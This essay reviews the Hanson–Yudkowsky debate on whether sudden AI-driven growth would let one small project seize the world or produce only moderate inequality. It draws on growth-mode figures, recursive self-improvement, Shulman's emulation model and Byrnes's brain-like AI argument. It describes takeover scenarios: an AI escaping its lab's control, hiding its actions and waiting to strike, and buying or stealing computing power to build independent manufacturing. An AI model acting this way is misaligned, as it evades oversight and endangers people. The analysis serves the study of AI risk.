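# Sudden AI-Driven Growth: Takeover by One Small Project, or Moderate Inequality?

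## Two predictions about a sudden jump in growth

Sudden AI-driven growth is the hypothesis that machines able to do most human work would make the world economy double in months or weeks, instead of the couple of decades it takes now. People who take the hypothesis seriously disagree about who would gain the most. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of AI, debated this at length in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared.

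Hanson stated both of the main predictions in a short post that June, *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He wrote that some people worried that "an AI in some basement" might grow within a few weeks until it could take over the world. He thought history suggested "only a moderate amount of inequality". A *basement takeover* means that one small project, or the single AI it builds, gains enough power within weeks or months to control the world. *Moderate inequality* means that early adopters of a new way of growing gain more than everyone else, but by a limited factor and without displacing them.

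In a November 2008 post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. Hanson wrote that they agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that somebody should already be working on how to make it friendly.

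### Growth modes

Hanson bases his forecast on a view of economic history as a series of *growth modes*, long periods in which the economy, or population as a proxy for it, doubles at a roughly steady interval. A *growth transition* is the switch from one mode to a much faster one.

Hanson gave the figures in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Over roughly two million years of foraging, about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, or about 250 times as fast. After the industrial revolution, the doubling time of world output fell toward about 15 years, about 60 times as fast as the farming rate.

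Suppose the next transition is as large as those two. Dividing the doubling time of fifteen years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, while one that doubles every three weeks grows by a factor of around a hundred thousand.

Hanson himself wrote "a week to a month", which does not follow from 15 years. He probably drew on an older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product reaching back two million years. In the fit he preferred, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. (On that fit, growth has not yet reached the full industrial pace, because the switch from farming is very gradual and reaches its midpoint only in 2020.) Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives five and a half weeks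 and nine days, close to his range.

| Mode | Rounded figures, 2008 | Preferred fit | Alternative fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years | 860 years |
| Intermediate | none | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

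The two fits differ in how they join one mode to the next. The alternative fit adds the modes, as if the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. The preferred fit combines the output *x* of the old mode and the output *y* of the new one as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), which is the same as adding them when *a* = 1. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. He took this to mean that farming mostly displaced foraging, since both needed the same land and labour, while industry and the older economy helped each other grow.

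Both curves fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but the doubling times they forecast range from under two weeks to four years. The preferred fit is also not clearly better at forecasting. When Hanson refitted both curves using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century and the preferred fit predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The record therefore supports a doubling time of a few years about as well as one of weeks.

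The starting figure of 15 years is also a little low. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the same history, lists the recent doubling times of world output: 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, 20 for the one that ended in 1995, and more than 20 since. Starting from 20 years makes the range one to four months, a change too small to matter here.

A more serious doubt is whether distinct modes exist at all. Growth may instead have accelerated continuously, with the growth rate *g* rising with the size of the economy *y* as *g* = *s* × *y*ᴮ. If *B* is above zero, growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas exponential growth (*B* = 0) has a constant doubling time. In the comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a modeller who had fitted this equation put *B* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000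 BCE. He also granted that the accelerations may have come in episodes, as Hanson holds, and that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal reasoning.

The choice between these pictures matters less than one might expect for whether very fast growth is possible. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, points out that both leave room for explosive growth this century. But its author sees no strong reason for the modes to follow any particular pattern in timing or size, and that seems right. Two measured jumps are little to base a range on. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, adds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, so a return to that trend would itself be a sharp change from growth in living memory.

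Hanson argues in the IEEE Spectrum article that AI could cause such a jump because it could replace human labour, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. By contrast, most innovations improve one small sector, and no other sector is large enough to move the whole economy very far. A factory can turn out machine workers much faster than parents and schools can turn out human ones, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. He expected the first such machines to be emulations, computer models of scanned human brains, but the argument applies to any machines that match people at most mental tasks, even if they are no cleverer.

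### Outside views and inside views

Hanson called his method an *outside view*, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases. An *inside view* reasons from the details of the case at hand. He took the distinction from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, and he had been applying it to technology for some years. In a 2005 message to a futurist mailing list, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture how an innovation might come about and never look up how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky was already objecting in the same thread. He argued that a real outside view is available when somebody can check what happened the last dozen times people tried pretty much the same thing, and that picking analogies to suit an argument doesn't count, even with statistics attached.

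He returned to the point in June 2008 with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato trusts outside views everywhere and so concludes that death is just like sleep. Hanson protested in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best, or said that it trumped inside views. Later, in a comment under *Outside view as conversation-halter*, he agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum.

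In the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Yudkowsky argues that the best way to make a prediction depends on how well people understand the parts of the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown one because they can predict how each part will behave. Past results are a better guide for projects that resemble many earlier ones, where people are often too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. But when the underlying causes change, people who rely on past results will only argue about which cases are similar. For these problems he recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and accepting only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the evidence strongly favors one side. Hanson replied that economists have tested their concepts of growth on many different systems over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely developed his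 concepts on his own.

An outside view is reliable when it draws on a dozen or so nearly identical cases, but Hanson had only two or three transitions. He himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as it had. But if the weak inside view yields only loose conclusions, it is hard to use it to support one as specific as a single small project controlling the world.

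### Speed, inequality and control

How fast growth becomes, how unequal the actors end up, and whether one of them controls the rest are separate questions. People can easily conflate them by inferring from "the economy will double every month" that "whoever gets there first will own everything".

Whether faster growth increases inequality depends on how the time lag between a leader and its rival changes. Suppose the rival is always one year behind and both grow at the same rate. If they double every 15 years, the leader is about 5% ahead. If they double every month, the leader is 4,096 times as large, because a year contains twelve doublings. That seems to fit a takeover by one small project. But if copying speeds up along with everything else, so that the lag stays at one-fifteenth of a doubling time, the leader is about 5% ahead at any growth rate.

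An actor's share of the world's wealth also doesn't determine how much control it has. A very rich actor may still depend on suppliers and neighbours who can refuse it things, while one with a modest share of world output might be able to disarm everyone else with the right weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to secure control a *decisive strategic advantage*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It cautions that what counts as sufficient depends on the period, since a technology that could have dominated the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also warns that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

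Another pair of terms describes where the rapid progress happens. In a *local takeoff* it happens inside one project, while in a *global takeoff* it happens across an economy of many actors who trade with and copy one another. The wording comes from Yudkowsky, who told Hanson that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a less confusing title than "Friendliness Factors" for Hanson's list of factors that make the winner of a technical race more or less dominant. A local takeoff would naturally lead to a basement takeover, though it could stall before the project gained control. A global takeoff fits moderate inequality best but does not guarantee it, since one participant in a booming world economy could still conquer the others.

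### Small in what, unequal in what

"Small" can mean few people or few resources. UberTool, an imaginary company that Hanson invented for the debate, was small in both senses compared with the industries it hoped to take over. One team would spend millions on tools for making better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. But a group can have few people and large resources, like thirty researchers with the use of a ten-billion-dollar data centre. The extreme case is a single AI running on a great deal of hardware, with no people. Evidence about the price of computing therefore helps us judge whether a poor project can win, but is of little use in judging whether a few people in charge of a rich one could.

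Inequality needs to be measured with the same care. Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), posted the day before his forecast, measures it by number of descendants. He estimated that Western Europeans gained less than a factor of 2.5 by this measure from starting the industrial revolution, though he added that they gained more in GDP. A reader commented that the inequality that matters is in power. This is a good objection, because a group can rule a continent without outnumbering its inhabitants, so even a modest gain in descendants is compatible with a great deal of domination.

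People earn income both from work and from what they own. In Hanson's scenario, human labour no longer earns most income, while the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build or run the machines, grows about as fast as the economy. Inequality between competing firms and countries could therefore stay moderate while owners everywhere became far richer than people who had only their labour to sell.

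### The possible winners

Hanson's post contrasted a takeover by one small project in a basement with a broad, uneven spread of gains, but there are many possibilities between the two. One of his first readers raised one in a comment under *Outside View of Singularity*. He called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and warned that competitors might have governments behind them. He expected a government to end up with such an AI no matter who developed it or where.

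There are more than two possible outcomes. The winner might be a basement project, a large company with its own data centres, or a state that builds or seizes the technology. It might also be a bloc of states, since Hanson thought that Western Europe as a whole, more than Britain, gained from industry. Moderate inequality is the prediction that nobody wins, meaning that many actors grow richer at different rates and none can dictate to the others. A proof that no basement project could ever afford the attempt would rule out a basement takeover, but not a takeover by a company, state or bloc.

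## The case that one small project could take over

Yudkowsky's case that one small project could take over starts from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it would unquestionably follow once the first such machine existed.

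*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes this idea from the economic speed-up that Hanson forecasts. Nothing in Hanson's model is smarter than an existing human, whereas Yudkowsky asks what happens when something smarter does the research. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who stated the assumption behind Good's argument as a *proportionality thesis*: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If δ is 10%, ten generations of machines multiply the starting level of intelligence by about 2.6, and the growth continues after that. But if each generation gains less than the one before, intelligence may level off long before it reaches an alarming level.

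### Cascades, insights and cycles

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, gives several reasons why steady effort can produce sudden results. One is the *cascade*, in which one improvement makes a different one easy to reach. Farming kept people in one place, which led to repeated trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. He guesses that something similar happened to our ancestors, with better modelling of other apes leading to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting one another, though he admits that we can't learn the order from fossils. This could happen without natural selection speeding up, once it reached a point where each step led to the next.

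An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Yudkowsky thought that programmers with insights into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without them, and that an AI would jump ahead once it could do AI theory itself.

In a *cycle*, the output of each round is the input to the next. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction could sustain itself only once the fifty-seventh layer was added. A commenter under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that the story might suit Hanson better, because Fermi used a well-tested model to predict which layer would matter, while Yudkowsky was mostly warning that surprises happen. The objection seems fair. The reactor shows that a small change can have a huge effect, but not whether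 AI research has a threshold or where it would be.

### An improver that improves itself

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a threshold is recursion. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he treats evolution and human thought as *optimization processes*, which find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not redesign evolution. People used brains with the same parts as those of the first farmers to produce science and computers. In both cases the products improved at an accelerating rate, while the process that made them, which he calls a protected level, stayed almost unchanged.

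A few inventions did reach the protected level. Sexual reproduction changed how evolution searches, and writing and science changed how people think. Yudkowsky believes history sped up after each of them, even though they were crude compared with a cat or a brain. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would have no protected level.

He illustrated the difference to Hanson with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at constant speed covers distance linearly. If its speed were proportional to the distance already covered, that distance would grow exponentially. But he expected a very weak AI to fail to improve itself, much as a chimpanzee would fail if told to redesign its own brain. So self-improvement would make no progress below some level of ability and explosive progress above it.

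Hanson tested this theory against the historical record. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and thought that perhaps two of them matched Yudkowsky's middle rank of changes and none matched the top rank. More recently, the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar factors, although Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the first jump should be by far the largest. Hanson granted that the fossil record is too poor for a strong test, but this was the only quantitative check either man made on the theory, and the results went somewhat against it.

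### The return on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky later tried to make the argument precise. His central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to get better algorithms, faster hardware or more hardware.

Suppose each unit of improvement makes *k* further units possible. One initial unit leads to *k* more, then *k*², then *k*³. If *k* is below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9 that limit is 10, and with *k* = 0.99 it is 100. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

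| Rounds completed | Total, *k* = 0.9 | Total, *k* = 1 | Total, *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.86 | 11 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 51 | 1,281 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 101 | about 152,000 |

In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The count grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, and without them *k* was 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

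The speed of an explosion depends on both *k* and how long each round takes. An AI can rewrite its software, or move onto computers that already exist, much faster than anyone can build a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's scenario requires *k* to be well above 1 for these quick rounds alone.

It also needs *k* to stay there. A programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, as Yudkowsky himself noted, and the easy improvements may run out. Suppose *k* starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 every round. Growth looks explosive at first, but the improvements shrink from the seventh round on and total about 27. A high starting *k* could therefore lead to anything from a modest burst to a takeover.

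Yudkowsky describes three stances on the size of the return. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so an AI that invests *w* gets back only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, where it stays. In the "intelligence combustion", which he attributes to Hanson, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and no single AI matters much next to billions of people. The "intelligence explosion" is the only stance in which *k* is far enough above 1, and the rounds short enough, for one AI to race ahead.

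His evidence for the explosion is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so advances do not seem to have become exponentially harder for selection to produce. He calls this version incredibly oversimplified, but it does count against the fizzle. Still, selection worked on whole populations of animals, and the difficulty may be quite different for engineers working on software.

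Even a large *k* doesn't determine who would win. Yudkowsky asks his question about both a single AI improving itself and a global population of AIs. If many AIs shared their improvements, *k* could be above 1 for the population but below 1 for each AI alone. The growth would then be explosive and global. For a basement takeover, one project has to have a *k* above 1 by itself and prevent everyone else from getting its gains.

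### A project that needs no trade

Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts during the 2008 debate, described how a project might keep its gains. His example in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection is a project that has just made the first brain emulations cheap enough to replace skilled workers. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving the design, *h* the hardware that the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

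d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at a steady interval, and ten times the hardware makes that interval a tenth as long. If *e* rises faster than *s*, each doubling takes less time than the last. Shulman concluded that a project with a lot of hardware would do best to run copies of its own engineers and have them make cheaper copies, while outsiders would have to keep hiring people.

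Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that using an emulation in-house costs the project the rent it could have charged for it, so the project has no special advantage in buying from itself. James Miller, an economist who also took part, added that a rival with a promising design could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that selling the technology would let others copy it, and that until then the project would earn a far higher return on research than anyone else.

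Hanson is right about the accounting. But a project will accept the lost rent if it expects in-house research to be worth more, and rivals can't rent what it refuses to offer. How soon rivals can make something as good for themselves matters more. Shulman also doubted the project would stay private. He expected governments to seize the technology if they learned of it, which would make the winner a state.

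Yudkowsky went further and argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would have little reason to trade with people at all. Economists teach that both sides can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything, but people don't trade ideas with chimpanzees, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than its help is worth. People also couldn't simply adopt an AI's improvements, because they can't install a better algorithm in their own heads.

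At first, however, the AI would depend on other people's electricity and chips. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it starts by improving its software and buying or stealing access to far more computers. It then solves scientific problems that people have been unable to solve, and uses the results to build its own advanced manufacturing. After that, it no longer needs anything that others could withhold. The scenario depends heavily on the step from being very good at research to having independent manufacturing. Past experience gives the least guidance about this step, because no research group has built a self-sufficient industrial base without first depending on others for a long time.

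### The first replicator and the human brain

Yudkowsky thinks two events in history resemble what he expects. The earlier one happened when the first *replicator* appeared, meaning the first molecule or group of chemicals that made copies of itself. Before then, good accidents did not build on one another, so a long-lived star, for example, did not make the next star last longer.

In his collection with Hanson, Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose the replicator had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming by accident, and then made ten billion copies of itself. The pattern would then be ten billion times easier to find, but still extremely rare. Copying errors mattered much more, because some of the faulty copies replicated better, and this began a search that led to all later life, in which the nearby molecules had no share. Yudkowsky calls this the first world takeover,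 though he says that evolution took over, not the original molecule.

The later event is the evolution of the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and share about 95% of their genetic material, but chimpanzees have nothing close to our technology. Once humans could pass on ideas through language, they kept improving those ideas, and chimpanzees took no part in that process.

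Farming and industry are poor comparisons in his view, because the same kind of brain produced both. He did concede in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that farming was a watershed. A hundred times as many people probably didn't do a hundred times as much useful thinking, but farming led to writing and to specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. He could also accept Hanson's kind of forecast, with an economy that doubled every seven years, if the next big thing were as modest as a series of drugs, each worth five IQ points. He objected to forecasting the same doubling time for an AI that could redesign itself.

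Hanson's best reply was that people copy one another's innovations, which limits how far the first to have them gets ahead. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind human brains, so that improvement could spread only as humans spread. Yudkowsky answered that people would likewise be unable to copy improvements to an AI's mind. Hanson then asked why the improvements would not spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky had said that an economy of AIs sharing improvements was unlikely, but he gave no reason in that exchange.

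The two precedents show that a new kind of optimizer can far outpace everything else when nothing else can copy it. They are weaker support for a takeover by a single project, because the human brain benefited a whole species of rival groups, none of which came to control the rest. Both events were also extremely slow. By Hanson's figures, people foraged for about two million years before they farmed, so the precedents offer no support for a takeover within weeks or months.

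### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over from Hanson in arguing the opposing, gradualist side of the debate. Hanson had expected brain emulations to come first, and machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In September 2021 Yudkowsky told him that he did not expect this. On his main view, growth stays at around 5% a year and then everyone dies within seconds, without any period of 3,000% growth. He would accept Christiano's test only if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the year in which output doubled.

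Yudkowsky expects the struggle for control to be over before AI has much effect on output, so he rejects the idea of a fast-growing economy in which some people gain more than others. One reason is that regulation and slow adoption hold output to its trend. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months. Another is that an AI's incentive to act can change abruptly even when its ability does not. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, but it may have good reason to strike once it can hide everything.

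Christiano argued that a slightly less capable AI should come before an incredibly capable one, and should already transform the world. He said the gap between chimpanzees and humans arose because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the effect. He pointed to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which added only a little to earlier methods but still broke the trend in playing strength. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. These cases show that abrupt effects are possible, but he chose them because they were abrupt, so we can't infer from them how common such effects are.

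### What deep learning changed

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected people to write the first powerful AI by hand, using deep insights into how intelligence works. He had given up forecasting from the price of computers because the hardware an AI needed would depend on how clever its designers were. Deep learning developers instead train very large networks on huge amounts of data, adjusting the networks little by little, and often don't understand what the networks have learned.

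Yudkowsky conceded in the 2021 discussions that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he had argued to Hanson implied. He granted that it offered another way to reach some abilities, by learning shallow patterns from more data than any animal could take in. He also allowed that enlarging an experiment might produce a sudden jump without any self-improvement. In one story he told Christiano, which he offered as one possibility among many, the AI starts out inside DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and escapes the staff's control after they give it ten times as much computing power.

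He took his mistake as a sign that events can be more extreme than the claims he is sure of, so it did not make him more optimistic. But the concession matters a great deal for who could win. At today's training costs, a leading project may have few people but needs a lot of resources, so it would run in a large company's data centre rather than a "basement".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also starts from present-day AI. They argue that companies grow these systems more than they design them, and can't control what goals the systems will have. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, including its makers. In this version a single AI takes over, and the size of the organisation that built it hardly affects the outcome.

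### A different kind of AI, on cheap hardware

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the fullest recent defence of the idea that an actual basement project could take over. Byrnes, who studies the brain for the sake of AI safety, doesn't think that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI to do so, one that learns roughly the way a brain does. He guesses, with little confidence, that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

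Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a rather small genome. With that one design, people have learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. If somebody found the core, he thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run an AI at human level and human speed. Training would take at most a thousandth of the computing used for the language models of 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten high-end chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

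He also expects very little warning. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 more person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it was useful. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, and little more to get it far beyond that.

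Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think the argument needs recursive self-improvement. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Yudkowsky stresses the growing effort that an AI can apply to improving itself, while Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be so low that human effort is enough. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else, and the critical moment will have passed.

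A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues for a slower transition. Early versions of the new method would presumably be inefficient, so they would first be useful on enormous clusters of chips, perhaps combined with language models. The commenter expects somebody with such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took years to develop. The commenter estimates that even in Go, moving from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computing.

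This objection is serious because, if it is right, the owners of large clusters would be ahead at the stage when a lead would matter. Byrnes anticipated it, arguing that a slow transition would need a specific bottleneck, and he can't see what that would be. Inefficient early algorithms could plausibly be one. In a July 2026 note, he argues that the many small algorithmic gains in language models, to the extent that they are real, come from those models' dependence on data and computing, and that brain-like AI would not repeat the pattern. He may be right, but nobody can check until brain-like AI exists.

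If ten chips are enough, a small team can afford to try, but so can its rivals. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He still expects that one AI could crush the others, because the first to seize spare chips and other unguarded opportunities could use them to seize more. It would have to secure its position before a second group learned the method and finished a training run, which takes only a couple of weeks.

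## The case for moderate inequality

Hanson expects moderate inequality because he thinks early adopters of a new growth mode have always gained more than others, but by less with each growth transition. The pioneers of the next transition should therefore not gain enough to rule everyone else.

*Outside View of Singularity* lists four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Hanson adds an even earlier case, in which our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry displaced far fewer outsiders. With so few events, the forecast depends on how good the reasons are for expecting the trend to continue, and Hanson gives three.

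### Why the first movers gained less each time

One possible reason is that each new mode had fewer generations per doubling time. A group that raises slightly more children than its neighbours gains a little each generation, and these gains compound. If a generation lasts 25 years, one doubling took about 10,000 generations under foraging, 36 under farming and less than one under industry. If the pioneers' head start lasted one doubling time and gave them 1% more surviving children per generation, foragers would replace everyone else, farmers would gain about 43% on their neighbours, and industrialists less than 1%.

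Hanson warned that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts, and machines could make generations very short. If the economy doubled every month and a factory could copy its machines in a day, each doubling would contain 30 generations, almost as many as under farming. Software can be copied even faster. Short generations could therefore widen the gap next time, and Hanson called only his other two reasons relatively robust trends.

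People have become better at sharing information, so a useful method can spread without its inventors' descendants displacing everyone else.

The other trend is growing interdependence. A firm that needs its rivals' goods can't easily destroy those rivals, and some of its gains go to them as suppliers. Hanson thought this was why Britain, which started the industrial revolution, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. As trade ties larger regions together, he expects small groups will find it harder to displace others.

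A reader commented that neither trend applies to a basement AI that doesn't need to share information or rely on other thinkers. This is a good objection, because both trends describe people who traded with their rivals and could not stop them from copying, while an AI project might try to avoid trading and prevent copying.

### UberTool and Engelbart

UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret, is a project of this kind. Hanson says one tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. A better lathe might help engineers build a better drill, which might help them build a better lathe. When such cycles are short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly. These bursts of improvement usually end soon, though. Hanson thought no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world's growth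 rate substantially.

He asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists reviewing UberTool's business plan. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, but he wanted to know what could convince them that the company had such a chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would need an invention on the scale of animal or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He would also distrust a founder who talked about return on investment, because he thought someone who really expected to take over the world would not act that way.

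Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had come closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world, and its tools do not seem to have made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools.

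Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools. If a set of tools needs 5,000 small insights and each person finds one a year, a team of 50 would need a century, and a community of 50,000 about five weeks.

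An AI project might avoid this problem by running 50,000 copies of its AI. If careful thought is enough to produce the insights, the copies can replace the community. But if people find the insights by using tools in many unfamiliar situations, the project has to release its tools, which gives rivals a chance to learn from them too.

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about this, since it is a single case and his team ran short of money. It does show that knowing roughly what the future will look like is not enough to dominate it. Yudkowsky found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart's team lacked *recursivity*, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a new resource for it or changes how it is built. A mouse might make an engineer a little faster without improving the engineer's brain.

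### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson next tried to work out what determines the size of a lead in general. He imagined several firms racing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed factors that affect how much better the best firm's product will be than the others'. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and suggested more, many of which Hanson added to his list. In the table, a dagger marks the factors Yudkowsky suggested.

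| Kind of factor | Widens the gap | Narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Unequal resources; past wins that make the next win easier; assets that are cheap to seize and defend†; long or costly development; recursivity† | Separate niches where several competitors can survive |
| Lumpiness | Quality that depends on a few crucial choices; very different designs† | Quality that depends on many small choices |
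| Leaks | Legal barriers to sharing information or standards | Knowledge of rivals' work; shared standards; shared values† |
| Interdependence | Firms that supply themselves | Firms that need one another's products |
| Social limits | Weak enforcement of limits on power† | Antitrust action†; agreements to share gains†; lack of ambition†; winners that split into separate competitors† |

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones. It affects how far ahead the best firm can get. Suppose each design choice is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and a product's quality is the percentage that turn out well. With four choices, the typical deviation from the average is 25 percentage points. With 10,000 choices, it is half a point, so the best firm is barely ahead.

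Suppose each product's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. With more competitors, the winner is then further above the average but closer to its nearest rival. The best of three products scores 75 on average and the second best scores 50. With nine products, the best scores 90 and the second best scores 80.

Hanson thought the gap narrowed with farming and industry mainly because information leaked more easily, partly thanks to shared standards. Yudkowsky focused mostly on recursivity and on how past wins help a competitor win again. He thought these explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would build on past wins more than human teams with tools do.

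Recursivity adds something to Hanson's list because it determines how many rounds of improvement the leader completes before rivals can copy it. Suppose each round makes a project 1% more capable and rivals are always a year behind. A project that completes one round a year will be 1% ahead, while one that completes a round every day will be about 38 times as capable as its rivals. If rivals are a week behind, daily rounds put the leader only 7% ahead. The size of the lead therefore depends on both Hanson's leaks and Yudkowsky's recursivity, and neither man quantified them in this exchange.

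### One project against the rest of the world

In 2014 Hanson restated his argument on Overcoming Bias after reading *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about the dangers of very capable AI. Bostrom thought a project would likely go from roughly human ability to surpassing all of humanity combined in anywhere from minutes to years. Hanson asked how one project could possibly innovate faster than everyone else put together.

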